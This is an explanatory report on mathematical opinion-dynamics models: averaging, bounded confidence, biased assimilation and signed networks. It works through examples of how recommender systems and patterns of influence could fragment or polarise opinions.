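# Opinion-dynamics models of recommender systems and polarisation: bounded confidence, signed networks and the limits of the homophily assumption

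## What are these models, and what do they assume about who meets whom?

Opinion dynamics is the mathematical study of how people's views change as they influence one another. Social scientists began it in the 1950s, and physicists, economists and computer scientists have since joined them. *Opinion Dynamics* (Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan, 2025) describes the structure that models across the field share: each person is a node in a network, each opinion is a number, and an update rule computes the next opinions from the current ones. Many modellers have since added a recommender system, the software that chooses which posts, videos or accounts an online platform shows each user. They want to know whether it pushes users' opinions further apart.

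The number representing an opinion usually lies between 0 and 1, or between -1 and 1, where the ends represent complete opposition and complete support. This is a crude summary of what anyone thinks about, say, foreign aid, but unlike a yes-or-no variable, it allows two people to disagree a little or a lot and their disagreement to grow. Mäs and Flache (2013), in *Differentiation without Distancing*, prefer a continuous scale for this reason.

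### Averaging, and the puzzle it leaves

The simplest update rule is repeated averaging, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974 and which others had used in similar forms before. At every step, each person moves to a weighted average of their own opinion and their neighbours' opinions:

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion at step t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight i gives to j's opinion. Each person's weights add up to 1 and stay fixed.

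Suppose Ben knows both Ana and Cleo, who don't know each other. Ana starts at 0, Ben at 0.2 and Cleo at 1, and at each step everyone averages their own opinion with those of the people they know. After one step Ana is at 0.1 (the average of 0 and 0.2), Ben at 0.4 and Cleo at 0.6. After three steps they are at 0.31, 0.37 and 0.43, and they keep approaching 0.371. That figure is a weighted average of their starting opinions, with a weight of three sevenths on Ben's and two sevenths on each of the others'. Ben's counts for more because both Ana and Cleo listen to him.

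The particular numbers don't matter much. An average can't lie outside the values that go into it, so the highest opinion never rises and the lowest never falls. If the network is connected, meaning that a chain of contacts joins every person to every other, lower opinions eventually pull down the highest, and the range shrinks towards zero. There are exceptions, such as two people who each ignore their own view and copy the other's, and so swap opinions for ever. Giving everyone some weight on their own opinion rules that out.

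Homophily, the tendency for similar people to have contact with each other, does not prevent this. In *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012) measured disagreement as the sum, over all links, of the squared difference of opinion multiplied by the link's weight. They proved that averaging never raises this total on any connected network with symmetric links, however homophilous. With a weight of 1 on each link, the total for Ana, Ben and Cleo falls from 0.68 to 0.13 in one step.

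The measure counts only linked pairs, so it would show little disagreement between two opposed camps with hardly any ties between them, a weakness Dandekar and colleagues acknowledge. If one counts all pairs instead, averaging can increase disagreement for a while. For example, if two celebrities hold opinions of 0 and 1, and each has a thousand followers who start at 0.5, one round of averaging moves the first celebrity's followers to 0.25 and the second's to 0.75. The split closes again as long as the celebrities have some link to each other, and nobody ever moves beyond the original extremes.

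Opinions in real populations often fail to converge, and in some populations they move further apart. In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson, looking at studies of divided communities, wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get such an outcome from a model. The political scientist Robert Axelrod asked a related question in 1997: if people grow more alike when they interact, why do any differences survive? *Models of Social Influence* (Flache, Mäs and colleagues, 2017) reviews two decades of answers. One is that people are stubborn. If they always give some weight to their initial opinion, disagreement shrinks but persists. Bounded-confidence models assume that people who differ too much don't influence each other, and models with negative influence let people move away from those they dislike or strongly disagree with. Mäs and Flache offer another answer, in which people exchange arguments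 rather than positions. Two mild supporters of a policy can each give the other a new reason to support it, and both become more extreme. Averaging can't produce this effect, because the average of two equal opinions is the same opinion.

### Exposure and influence

Each of these models contains an exposure rule, which sets whose opinion or which content a person encounters, and an influence rule, which sets how the encounter changes the person's opinion. DeGroot's weights combine the two, so a small wᵢⱼ might mean that i rarely hears from j, or that i hears from j every day but is barely influenced.

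Mäs and Flache separate the exposure rule, which determines who meets whom, from the influence rule, which determines how a meeting changes opinions. In their simulation, the chance of meeting someone is proportional to that person's similarity raised to a power h. If two possible partners have similarities of 0.9 and 0.5, the more similar one gets 64% of the meetings at h = 1 and 99.5% at h = 9. The influence rule applies after the meeting, when the person adopts one of the partner's arguments. The simulation in *Polarization on Social Media* (2024) has the same division. Its exposure rule is a "bubble" containing the people closest in opinion to the user. Its influence rule is a formula in which another opinion attracts the user less the more distant it is, and can eventually repel them. The researchers could therefore change the width of the bubble and people's responses independently.

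This matters for recommenders because a platform controls what people see fairly directly but has much less influence over whether they find it convincing.

The word "homophily" can refer to a model's exposure rule or its influence rule. In the exposure rule, it means that people choose similar contacts or that a platform shows them similar contacts. In the influence rule, it means that similar contacts influence people more. Strictly speaking, this last meaning isn't homophily, since it concerns what happens after contact.

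Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026), in *Segregation Before Polarization*, simulated a social network in which all three are separate parts. Its 500 users each follow about 15 others and hold an opinion between -1 and 1. At each step, a user sees posts from the accounts they follow plus up to ten recommended posts.

- The platform's part is a recommender that searches recent posts for those closest to the user's opinion.
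- The influence part is a confidence threshold: the user moves towards the average of posts less than 0.45 away from their own opinion, and ignores the rest.
- The user's own choice comes in through rewiring. With some probability, the user unfollows an account whose post fell outside the threshold and follows the author of a recommended post that fell inside it.

Zhao and colleagues can replace the recommender with one that picks posts at random or one that suggests accounts with many shared connections, without changing the other parts.

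Most models are less careful, and the confusion usually comes from the confidence threshold. Mäs and Flache describe bounded confidence as people interacting only with those who hold similar opinions. Flache and colleagues describe it as dissimilar people meeting and failing to influence each other. The equations are the same either way, because dissimilar people leave each other's opinions unchanged in both cases. A platform can bring opponents into contact by changing the feed, but it can't do much to make them influence each other. So a result about "homophily" from such a model may be no guide to what a different recommender would do.

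Data on real networks have a similar problem, since links between like-minded people can have several causes besides a preference for similar others. Keijzer and Mäs (2022) note in *The complex link between filter bubbles and opinion polarization* that people also end up among similar others through geography, family and work, without preferring them. Friends may also be alike because they have already influenced each other, or a recommender may have connected people who were already alike.

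### How a recommender chooses

Modellers often reduce the recommender to a bias towards similar contacts. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes several simulations of this sort, including one by Sîrbu and colleagues in which a single parameter alters the probability of meeting someone who holds a similar opinion. A typical engagement-ranking system on a platform does something more roundabout:

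1. It gathers candidates, for example recent posts from accounts the user follows, posts popular with similar users, and items resembling those the user watched before.
2. It predicts engagement for each candidate, meaning the chance that this user will click, reply, share or keep watching.
3. It ranks the candidates by some combination of those predictions, and the user sees the top of the list.
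4. It logs what the user did.
5. It retrains on the log, so that the next predictions reflect the latest behaviour.

The fifth step completes the feedback loop. The log contains responses only to items the system picked, so the system's earlier choices affect the data it uses for later ones. If it never shows a user conservative posts, it learns very little about how that user would respond to them.

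All of this can happen without opinions changing. If they do change, the loop has a second path, because what people see alters what they think, which alters what they click on. Social media adds a third path because users write the posts, so a user whose opinion shifts puts different material into everybody else's candidate pool. *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (2024) is a theoretical study of a system in which both the audience and the creators shift in this way.

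None of the five steps refers to opinions or how similar they are. Keijzer and Mäs argue that personalisation tends to produce similarity anyway, because it infers people's interests from their past behaviour and from the behaviour of people like them. Someone who watches a car show, for example, is shown more about cars. This is plausible for cars, but for politics it depends on what people react to. Suppose a user whose opinion is 0.3 has a 6% chance of replying to a post at 0.25 and a 9% chance of replying angrily to a post at 0.9. A recommender that matches opinions would show the first post, while one that ranks by the chance of a reply would show the second.

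### What counts as polarisation

In *Understanding Polarization*, Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017) found nine senses of "polarisation" in use and didn't think their list was complete. Some of these senses conflict. Spread is the distance between the two most extreme people, whatever everyone else thinks. Coverage is how much of the scale is occupied. Lower coverage means more polarisation, so by that measure alone perfect consensus would be close to the maximum.

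This report distinguishes three outcomes. Fragmentation occurs when a population splits into separate opinion clusters, even if the clusters are moderate or close together. Bipolarisation occurs when two internally uniform groups form far apart on the opinion scale. Affective polarisation is dislike between political camps. It can grow without anyone changing their opinion on any issue, so a model that has only one number per person, their opinion, can't represent it.

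A convenient index of bipolarisation is four times the variance of the distances between all pairs of people's opinions, with opinions measured on a 0 to 1 scale. In full consensus, every distance is 0, so the index is 0. In a large population split into two equal camps at the poles, very nearly half of all pairs are at distance 0 and half at distance 1, so the variance is about 0.25 and the index is about 1. Mäs and Flache report the standard deviation of the distances with opinions on a -1 to 1 scale, and squaring their figure gives this index.

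| Large population | Index |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone at the same opinion, moderate or extreme | 0 |
| Two equal camps at 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.04 |
| Opinions spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.22 |
| Three equal clusters at 0, 0.5 and 1 | 0.54 |
| 90% at one pole, 10% at the other | 0.59 |
| Two equal camps at the poles | 1 |

Simulations often start with evenly spread opinions, so their baseline is about 0.22 rather than 0. A population that fragments into two moderate camps scores far lower than it did at the start, even though it is now visibly split. The index also doesn't measure extremism as such, since a population that is unanimous on an extreme position scores 0.

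### The hypothesis and the objections

Much of this modelling sets out to test what Keijzer and Mäs call the personalisation-polarisation hypothesis, which holds that personalised feeds show people mostly views like their own, making those views more extreme and moving the camps apart. In its favour, plenty of evidence shows that people associate with similar others and that discussion among the like-minded can make opinions more extreme. Critics mostly reply that personalisation is too limited to have much effect. Browser histories show that people still read much of their online news on sites that don't filter for the individual, and research on Facebook found that its algorithm added less homophily than users' own choices did. One prominent study also found that the young, who spend the most time online, were the least polarised age group. Keijzer and Mäs answer that a little personalisation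 can have a large effect when millions of people influence one another, much as one extra degree makes no visible difference to water until it boils. This shows only that a large effect is possible. An objection that is harder to answer is that personalisation could have the opposite effect. If people recoil from views very distant from their own, a feed that hides those views should reduce polarisation, and exposing people to them could make it worse. Both versions are logically sound, and they can share the same exposure rule but differ in the influence rule.

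## How does bounded confidence split a population, and can it make opinions extreme?

The assumption behind bounded-confidence models has a root in social judgement theory, which the psychologists Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland published in 1961. In that theory, a person has a "latitude of acceptance" around their current attitude. People find messages inside that range reasonable and reject or avoid those outside it, according to *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks* (Luan, Ancona and colleagues, 2026). The theory also has a more distant latitude of non-commitment, where a message leaves the receiver's opinion unchanged, according to *Polarization on Social Media*. The models replace these zones with a single sharp cutoff, the confidence threshold ε.

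### Two versions of the rule

Two teams presented such models independently in 2000, according to Lorenz (2007), in *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*. In the version by Guillaume Deffuant and colleagues, two people meet at random at each step. If their opinions differ by more than ε, nothing happens. Otherwise each moves towards the other:

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + μ(xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t))

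xⱼ(t+1) = xⱼ(t) + μ(xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t))

The parameter μ, which is at most 0.5, sets how far they move. At 0.5 both adopt the midpoint.

Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence*, explored a version in which everybody updates at once. Each person takes the plain average of all opinions within ε of their own, including their own:

xᵢ(t+1) = (1/|Iᵢ(t)|) Σ xⱼ(t), summed over all j in Iᵢ(t)

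Here Iᵢ(t) is the set of people whose opinions are within ε of i's at step t, and |Iᵢ(t)| is the size of that set. This is DeGroot's averaging, except that the weights change as opinions move.

Take five people with opinions 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1, and apply the Hegselmann-Krause rule with two different thresholds:

| Step | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.45 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1 | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1 |
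| 1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.35, 0.73, 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.37, 0.66, 0.82 |
| 3 | no change | 0.38, 0.38, 0.47, 0.47, 0.62 |
| 4 | no change | 0.46 for everyone |

With the narrow threshold, the people at 0.4 and 0.8 ignore each other from the start, and the group settles into two clusters. With the wide threshold, they influence each other. The people at the two ends don't influence each other directly until the last step, but the people between them draw them toward the middle.

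Deffuant's version can give different results from the same start. At ε = 0.25 and μ = 0.5, suppose the people at 0.2 and 0.4 meet first. Both move to 0.3, which leaves the person at 0 permanently out of everyone's range. If the people at 0 and 0.2 meet first, the person at 0.4 is left out of range instead. Either way there are three clusters rather than two. With μ = 0.1, the people at 0.2 and 0.4 would move only to 0.22 and 0.38, and the person at 0 would still be within range of the one at 0.22. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Opinion dynamics: Statistical physics and beyond*, report the same effect in large populations: when people move slowly, those with intermediate opinions keep them long enough to bring outlying people towards the centre.

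### How many clusters?

If opinions start evenly spread between 0 and 1, a rule of thumb for Deffuant's model gives about 1/(2ε) major clusters, rounded down. Intuitively, each cluster collects people from about ε on either side, so it spans about 2ε. The rule gives five clusters at ε = 0.1 and two at ε = 0.25.

The rule is fairly accurate around the last transition. In *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization*, Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2019) used Deffuant's model with 500 people as the baseline for a study of biased partner selection. Two clusters gave way to one between ε = 0.25 and ε = 0.3. They counted an "effective" number of clusters, which gives small ones little weight, so a split of 490 people against 10 counts as 1.04 clusters. This matters because the rule doesn't count the few people left outside the main clusters. Starnini and colleagues put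 the threshold at 0.5 for a consensus that includes everyone in a very large population.

The rule does less well for the Hegselmann-Krause model. Starting from 625 random opinions, Hegselmann and Krause found two camps at ε = 0.15, where the rule predicts three, and consensus at 0.25, where it predicts two. The network matters too. According to Starnini and colleagues, the critical threshold for consensus in this model is about 0.2 if the number of contacts per person grows with the population, but 0.5 if it stays fixed. So people with the same tolerance might agree or split depending on how many others they can hear from.

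Hegselmann and Krause traced how a population splits, starting from 50 evenly spaced opinions with ε = 0.2. People at the ends hear only from one side, so they move inwards and cluster with their neighbours. These clusters then outweigh the thinly spread people near the middle and pull them outwards. At the sixth step, the gap in the middle exceeds ε. It can't close again, because the person on its left edge now averages only with people at or to the left of them, and the same holds in reverse on the right.

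Crowding can split even a small group. If five people hold opinions at 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and ε = 0.25, each opinion starts within ε of the next. After one step, the two people at 0 have pulled the person at 0.25 down to 0.19, while the person at 0.5 has stayed put, so the gap between them is now wider than ε.

### When a wider threshold breaks a consensus

Hegselmann and Krause (2002) described a population that moves in an orderly way from many opinions to two camps to consensus as the confidence threshold ε increases. Hegselmann withdrew part of that account in *Bounded Confidence Revisited* (2023). The transitions are irregular, as Lorenz had described in 2006, and a population that reaches consensus at one threshold can split at a larger one. The 2002 charts averaged 50 random starts for each value of ε, which probably hid much of this irregularity.

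More open-minded people can end up agreeing less, as an example with just eight people shows. Suppose five start with opinions at 0 and the other three at 0.05, 0.3 and 0.55.

- At ε = 0.26, the person at 0.3 doesn't hear the five at 0. This person stays close to the one at 0.55 for long enough to bring them along, and after four steps all eight agree on 0.09.
- At ε = 0.3, the person at 0.3 hears the five immediately and drops to 0.11 in one step. The person who started at 0.55 has only reached 0.43, which is now out of range, and stays there alone.

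Hegselmann also gave a procedure for finding every value of ε that makes a difference for a given start. It starts with ε equal to the smallest gap between two opinions, runs the process, and records the smallest distance that ever occurs between two people who ignore each other. That distance is the next value of ε. For the five people in the table, the procedure gives nine values: 0.2, 0.4, 0.411, 0.446, 0.533, 0.55, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Only the first two change the number of clusters, but the consensus opinion also changes, from 0.459 at ε = 0.4 up to 0.472 at 0.411, down to 0.464 at 0.446 and up to 0.481 at 0.533.

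The procedure needs exact fractions because standard computer arithmetic can misjudge a distance that falls exactly on the threshold. It evaluates 0.8 − 0.2 as 0.6000000000000001, so at ε = 0.6 a program would wrongly treat the people at 0.2 and 0.8 as too far apart to influence each other. One such error can change the rest of the simulation.

Hegselmann conjectured that the list of values is always finite, and Molignini (2025), in *Universality and Invariance in Hegselmann-Krause Opinion Dynamics*, offers a proof. One step is shaky because it assumes that an increasing sequence of numbers with an upper limit must end, whereas 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on continues forever. The conclusion still holds because the process can run only for a limited time, with a known limit that depends only on the number of people, so there are finitely many possible sequences of who hears whom. Molignini also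 proves that multiplying all opinions and ε by the same factor only rescales the outcome. The threshold of 0.45 in the simulation by Zhao and colleagues, whose scale runs from -1 to 1, is therefore equivalent to 0.225 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Why the range can't grow

In both basic models, as in DeGroot's averaging, nobody ever moves beyond the original extremes, however irregular the clusters. The threshold only determines which opinions enter the average. In Deffuant's model, the total distance between all pairs of people also falls whenever two people influence each other. Sîrbu and colleagues prove this for μ = 0.5 by considering a third person. If the third person's opinion lies outside the gap between the two, one of them moves closer to it and the other moves away by the same amount, so their combined distance from it stays the same. If it lies inside the gap, their combined distance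 from it shrinks. The distance between the two also shrinks, so the total falls.

Individuals can still become more extreme. In the table, the person at 0.8 moves to 0.9 when ε is 0.25, because the only other person they listen to is at 1. The polarisation index from the previous section can also rise, as it does for these five people, from 0.29 to 0.47. It rises even though the range shrinks from 1 to 0.7, because the index increases with agreement inside the camps as well as distance between them. A study that reports higher "polarisation" in a bounded-confidence model may therefore have found tighter clusters rather than more extreme people. The basic model can explain how a spread-out population fragments, including into two camps, but not how moderates come to hold views more extreme than anyone held at the start.

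### Biased assimilation

For opinions to become more extreme, people have to do something other than average them. Dandekar and colleagues, whose theorem about averaging and homophily appeared in the previous section, drew on a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper. The psychologists gave people on opposite sides of an issue the same mixed evidence, and both sides became more extreme. People had accepted the evidence that supported their view and criticised the rest, which psychologists call biased assimilation.

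To model it, Dandekar and colleagues treat an opinion x as a degree of support for one side and 1 − x as support for the other. A person gives extra weight to whatever supports the side they already favour. If a is the average opinion of their contacts, and they put no separate weight on their own old opinion, the rule is:

x(t+1) = xᵇa / (xᵇa + (1 − x)ᵇ(1 − a))

The exponent b is the strength of the bias, and b = 0 gives plain averaging.

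Consider two equal groups, one with opinions at 0.6 and one at 0.4, in which everybody has three contacts in their own group for each one in the other. The contacts of someone at 0.6 have an average opinion of 0.55. With b = 0, this person moves to 0.55, and the groups gradually merge. With b = 1, the person moves to 0.65, then to 0.71, and eventually to 1, while the other group goes to 0.

Dandekar and colleagues prove that two equal groups starting at mirror-image opinions can end up in one of three states, depending on the bias b and the homophily h. They define h as the density of ties within groups divided by the density between them, which is 3 in this example. If b is at least 1, the groups go to opposite poles, even when homophily is slight. If b is below 2/(h + 1), the groups reach consensus at 0.5. Between these values, they settle into a lasting disagreement short of the poles.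 The lower boundary is 0.5 when h = 3 and 0.2 when h = 9, so when bias is moderate, homophily can sustain a disagreement that more mixing would have ended.

The formula can also make opinions more extreme when everyone already agrees. With b = 1, someone at 0.6 among people who are all at 0.6 moves to 0.69, further than they did in mixed company. Much of the movement to the poles therefore comes from like-minded people reinforcing each other, so evidence that people discount opposing arguments wouldn't by itself confirm this model.

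Dandekar and colleagues also applied the idea to three simplified recommenders. Users own red and blue books, and a user's share of red books represents their opinion. One algorithm, SimplePPR, recommends the single book most strongly connected to the user through shared ownership. For someone with 60% red books, that book is almost always red, so the collection becomes more lopsided even if the user accepts both colours equally readily. Another, SimpleICF, picks one of the user's books at random and then recommends the book most similar to it. For the same user, it recommends red 60% of the time, which maintains the balance. But if the user is biased, accepting each colour in proportion to the share they own, 69% of accepted recommendations are red. The third, SimpleSALSA, also polarises only users who are biased in this way. So a small difference in how an algorithm picks from the same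 data can determine whether it polarises unbiased users.

### Extremists, lopsided thresholds and noise

Other modellers have kept bounded confidence and changed something else, most simply by adding people whose opinions never move. In plain averaging on a connected network, one such person eventually brings everyone to their own opinion, and two with different opinions keep the population divided. With bounded confidence their reach is limited, and stubborn extremists have the most influence when the people near them hear few moderates. If the person at 1 in the table refuses to move and ε is 0.25, the one at 0.8 moves to 0.9 and ends up at 1, so the upper camp becomes fully extreme. At ε = 0.45 the same refusal backfires, because the person who started at 0.8 also listens to the others and drifts to 0.51, out of the extremist's range. The four who can move then agree on 0.42.

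Thresholds can also differ from person to person. In simulations of both models, mixed populations of open-minded and closed-minded people have reached consensus even when both thresholds were too low to produce it in a uniform population. The average threshold therefore does not reliably predict how a mixed population will behave.

Hegselmann and Krause studied thresholds that are wider on one side than the other. If everyone listens more readily to the right, the eventual consensus moves to the right. The effect is larger when people on the right listen more to the right and people on the left listen more to the left. In their formula, the total window has a fixed width, and for a person with opinion x the share that faces right is mx + (1 − m)/2, where m is the strength of the bias. With a window of 0.4 and m = 0.5, someone at 0.6 listens to opinions up to 0.22 above their own and 0.18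 below. At m = 1, people at the very ends listen only outwards, where there is nobody, so they stay put and gradually attract the others. Even with a window of 0.6, which gives full consensus when it is symmetric, consensus breaks down at about m = 0.4, and stronger bias drives the camps further apart.

Bounded confidence does produce bipolarisation here, but only if some people start at the poles, because every update is still an average. The result also depends on the direction of the bias. In the Reddit and Twitter data that Luan and colleagues examined, lopsided confidence ranges typically extended further towards the locally mainstream position.

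A bounded-confidence simulation produces a permanent split only if influence falls to exactly zero beyond ε, which is a strong assumption. Suppose that people beyond ε keep 1% of the normal weight instead. The two clusters at 0.2 and 0.9 in the table then move slowly towards each other, come within 0.25 after 48 steps, and merge. In any fixed group where everyone always gives everyone else at least some minimum positive weight, the range of opinions keeps shrinking and permanent clusters are impossible. Real disagreements might just be slow to resolve, and a model with a soft threshold can represent that.

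Random changes of opinion can reconnect separate camps by moving someone close enough to the other camp to interact with it. They can also move someone past the most extreme existing opinion, so opinions are no longer confined to their initial range. Deffuant (2024) studied a version of the Hegselmann-Krause model that tracks the distribution of opinions rather than individuals, and found that adding a little noise only to the starting opinions made the transitions between different numbers of clusters much more complex. The pattern also depended on whether the computer divided the opinion scale into an odd or an even number of intervals, which is unrelated to how people influence each other.

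## How do friendly and hostile links produce opposed camps?

In a bounded-confidence model, two people who disagree strongly ignore each other. In a signed-network model, one person can also move away from another's view. Links are positive between friends and negative between foes, and the sign determines whether a person moves toward the other's view or away from it. In the simplest of these models, whether a population ends in two camps depends on how the positive and negative links are arranged.

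### Balanced triangles

In 1946 the psychologist Fritz Heider proposed that people form friendly ties with those who share their attitude to some third person or thing, and hostile ties with those who don't. Dorwin Cartwright and Frank Harary later restated the idea for networks. Three people who all know each other can have four patterns of links:

- Three friendships are balanced: the friend of my friend is my friend.
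- One friendship and two hostilities are balanced: two friends have a common foe.
- Two friendships and one hostility are unbalanced: somebody has two friends who are foes.
- Three hostilities are unbalanced: the enemy of my enemy is still my enemy.

A network of friendly and hostile links is balanced if every closed loop, such as a triangle, has an even number of hostile links. Harary proved that a network is balanced exactly when it can be split into two camps, with only friendly links inside them and only hostile links between them (one camp may be empty). You can test a network by putting any person in one camp, their friends in the same camp and their foes in the other, then doing the same for each of those people. The network is balanced if nobody has to be in both camps.

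Checking the triangles is enough to tell whether a network is balanced if everyone has a link to everyone else, but not if the network is sparser. For example, four people in a ring with one hostile link form no triangles, but they are unbalanced. A network without loops is always balanced, however many hostile links it has.

*Structural balance in complex networks* (Vaccario, Górski and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that balance is a matter of consistency. Two mutually hostile camps are perfectly balanced. A weaker definition rules out only loops with exactly one hostile link, so it also accepts three mutual foes and therefore any number of mutually hostile camps.

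### From signs to opinions

Altafini (2013), in *Consensus problems on networks with antagonistic interactions*, asked what becomes of repeated averaging when some links are hostile. Opinions can be positive or negative, with 0 as the neutral point, and they change continuously:

dxᵢ/dt = −Σⱼ |aᵢⱼ| (xᵢ − sgn(aᵢⱼ) xⱼ)

Here aᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between i and j, which is negative if they are foes, and sgn(aᵢⱼ) is its sign, +1 or −1. A friend pulls i towards the friend's opinion, while a foe pulls i towards the negative of the foe's opinion, so a foe at 0.4 pulls i towards −0.4.

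Suppose A and B are friends and C is the foe of both. Their opinions start at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, so all three are at least mildly in favour. The triangle is balanced, and A and B end at 0.233 while C ends at −0.233. If A and B are foes too, the triangle is unbalanced and all three end at 0. The table shows a step-by-step version with a strength of 0.2 for each link. Its last column uses a different rule, which the next part explains.

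| Step | C is the foe of both (A, B, C) | All three are foes (A, B, C) | C is the foe of both, repelling rule (A, B, C) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.38, 0.22, −0.10 | 0.30, −0.02, −0.10 | 0.62, 0.30, −0.02 |
| 2 | 0.29, 0.23, −0.18 | 0.20, −0.05, −0.12 | 0.68, 0.43, −0.21 |
| 3 | 0.26, 0.23, −0.21 | 0.16, −0.05, −0.10 | 0.81, 0.61, −0.52 |
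| Long run | 0.233, 0.233, −0.233 | 0, 0, 0 | no limit |

Altafini proved the general result for connected networks in which influence runs both ways along every link. If the network is balanced and has some hostile links, the two camps settle at opposite values. If it is unbalanced, every opinion goes to 0, whatever the starting opinions.

*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (2018) helps to explain this by giving each person an imaginary antipode who always holds the opposite opinion. A hostile link to C then works like a friendly link to C's antipode, so the model becomes ordinary averaging among twice as many people. In the balanced triangle, A, B and C's antipode form a group with no links to the other three. They settle at the average of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.1, which is 0.233. If all three people are foes, the links join all six in one ring, so all six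 must eventually agree, and A can agree with A's own antipode only at 0.

Since this is a form of averaging, nobody ends up further from 0 than the most extreme person was at the start. But the range of opinions can grow, which is impossible in plain averaging and in the basic bounded-confidence models. If everyone in the balanced triangle starts at 0.5, A and B end at 0.167 and C at −0.167, so a consensus splits into two camps on opposite sides of the issue.

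The signs of the links determine who belongs to which camp, but how far apart the camps end up depends on the starting opinions. If C starts at 0.8 instead of 0.1, the two sides' starting opinions cancel out and everyone ends at 0, even though the triangle is balanced.

In this model, hiding two foes from each other can also create two camps. Suppose A, B and C are all foes and a platform stops showing A and B each other's posts. The two remaining links don't form a loop, so the network is balanced. A and B end at 0.233 and C at −0.233, whereas all three would have ended at 0 if A and B had stayed in contact.

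These are long-run results, and they can take a very long time to appear. Suppose A is friends with both B and C, who are foes, and the friendships have a strength of 0.2 while the hostile link is only a hundredth as strong. The differences among the three halve about every three steps. Their shared opinion then drifts towards 0 but takes about 260 steps to halve, so for most practical purposes they have reached an ordinary consensus.

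One-way links, such as follows on many platforms, can change the result too. Suppose A and B are foes who hear only each other, while C hears both as friends and nobody hears C. The triangle is unbalanced because it has one hostile link. A and B still move from 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.2 and −0.2, because C can't affect them. C ends at 0 if C weights them equally, or at 0.1 if C gives A three times B's weight. *Bounded Confidence under Preferential Flip* (2016) describes a general result of this kind by Xia and colleagues, in which a balanced core splits into two opinions and everyone else spreads out between them.

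### Opposing a foe or moving away from one

Shi, Altafini and Baras (2017), in *Dynamics over Signed Networks*, call this treatment of foes the opposing rule and compare it with a repelling rule. Friends attract each other in the usual way under both, with a strength α. If i and j are foes, i's opinion changes as follows, where β is the strength of the hostile link:

Opposing: xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) − β(xⱼ(t) + xᵢ(t))

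Repelling: xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) − β(xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t))

The formulas differ by one sign but rest on different psychological assumptions. Under the opposing rule, people treat a foe's view as a guide to what to reject. If a politician they dislike is mildly in favour of a policy, they take that as a reason to be mildly against it. The rule therefore needs a neutral point that everyone recognises. Under the repelling rule, people want distance from their foes, and only the difference between the two opinions matters.

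The rules can therefore move the same person in opposite directions. Someone at 0.6 with a foe at 0.1 becomes more moderate under the opposing rule, because the foe's mirror image is at −0.1, but more extreme under the repelling rule. Two foes at 0.5 and −0.5 are already mirror images, so the opposing rule doesn't move them, while the repelling rule drives them further apart. If both are at 0.5, they stay there under the repelling rule but move towards the other side under the opposing rule. Whether people follow either rule is an empirical question for a later section.

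The opposing rule keeps opinions bounded as long as people move only part of the way towards the mirror image at each step. If they overshoot it by enough, opinions can diverge under this rule too. Under the repelling rule, hostile links widen differences and friendly links narrow them, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. In the last column of the table, C passes −1 at the fourth step and the gap keeps growing by 60% a step.

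Shi and colleagues point out that preventing this requires friendly links alone to connect everyone. In the triangle, C has no friends, so even very weak hostility drives opinions apart without limit from almost any start. If friendly links do connect everyone, opinions converge to their starting average unless hostility exceeds a critical strength, in which case they diverge. For example, when A is friends with both B and C, who are foes, the critical strength is half that of the friendships. With weaker hostility, all three settle on their starting average of 0.3, whereas the opposing rule would bring them to 0.

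Since opinion scales have ends, modellers often cap the repelling rule. Shi and colleagues analysed a capped version in which everyone is linked to everyone else and random pairs interact. They proved that the two camps almost always end at opposite ends of the scale if the network is balanced, hostility is strong enough and friends move less than halfway towards each other. The opposing rule produces this full bipolarisation only if people were that extreme to begin with. Three or more mutually hostile camps also go to the ends, so at least two of them end up with the same opinion despite their hostility. In some unbalanced networks with many friendships, each person keeps swinging from one end to the other.

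### Stubborn people and imperfect balance

Altafini's result is implausibly fragile because it requires perfect balance, which real networks are unlikely to have. One misplaced friendship in a population of millions can unbalance the network, and everyone then eventually becomes neutral. According to Vaccario and colleagues, the evidence for balance is strongest for triangles and weakest for whole systems.

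More recent models can avoid universal neutrality by making people stubborn. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, each person has a fixed internal opinion sᵢ and an expressed opinion zᵢ that responds to others. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Friedkin-Johnsen Model for Opinion Dynamics on Signed Graphs*, analysed a version with hostile links:

zᵢ(t+1) = (sᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ zⱼ(t)) / (1 + dᵢ)

Here aᵢⱼ is 1 for a friend and −1 for a foe, and dᵢ is the number of people i is linked to. Each person averages their internal opinion, their friends' expressed opinions and the negatives of their foes' expressed opinions.

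With internal opinions of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the expressed opinions in the balanced triangle settle at 0.325, 0.225 and −0.15. If all three are foes, they settle at 0.21, 0.01 and −0.04 rather than at 0. A's expressed opinion is then 0.4 times A's internal opinion, minus 0.1 times each of the others' internal opinions, so persuading B to support the policy would make A express less support for it.

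Zhou and colleagues explain such negative weights with a random walk that starts at A and follows links until it stops at someone's internal opinion. B's weight is the probability that the walk stops at B's opinion after crossing an even number of hostile links, minus the probability that it stops there after crossing an odd number.

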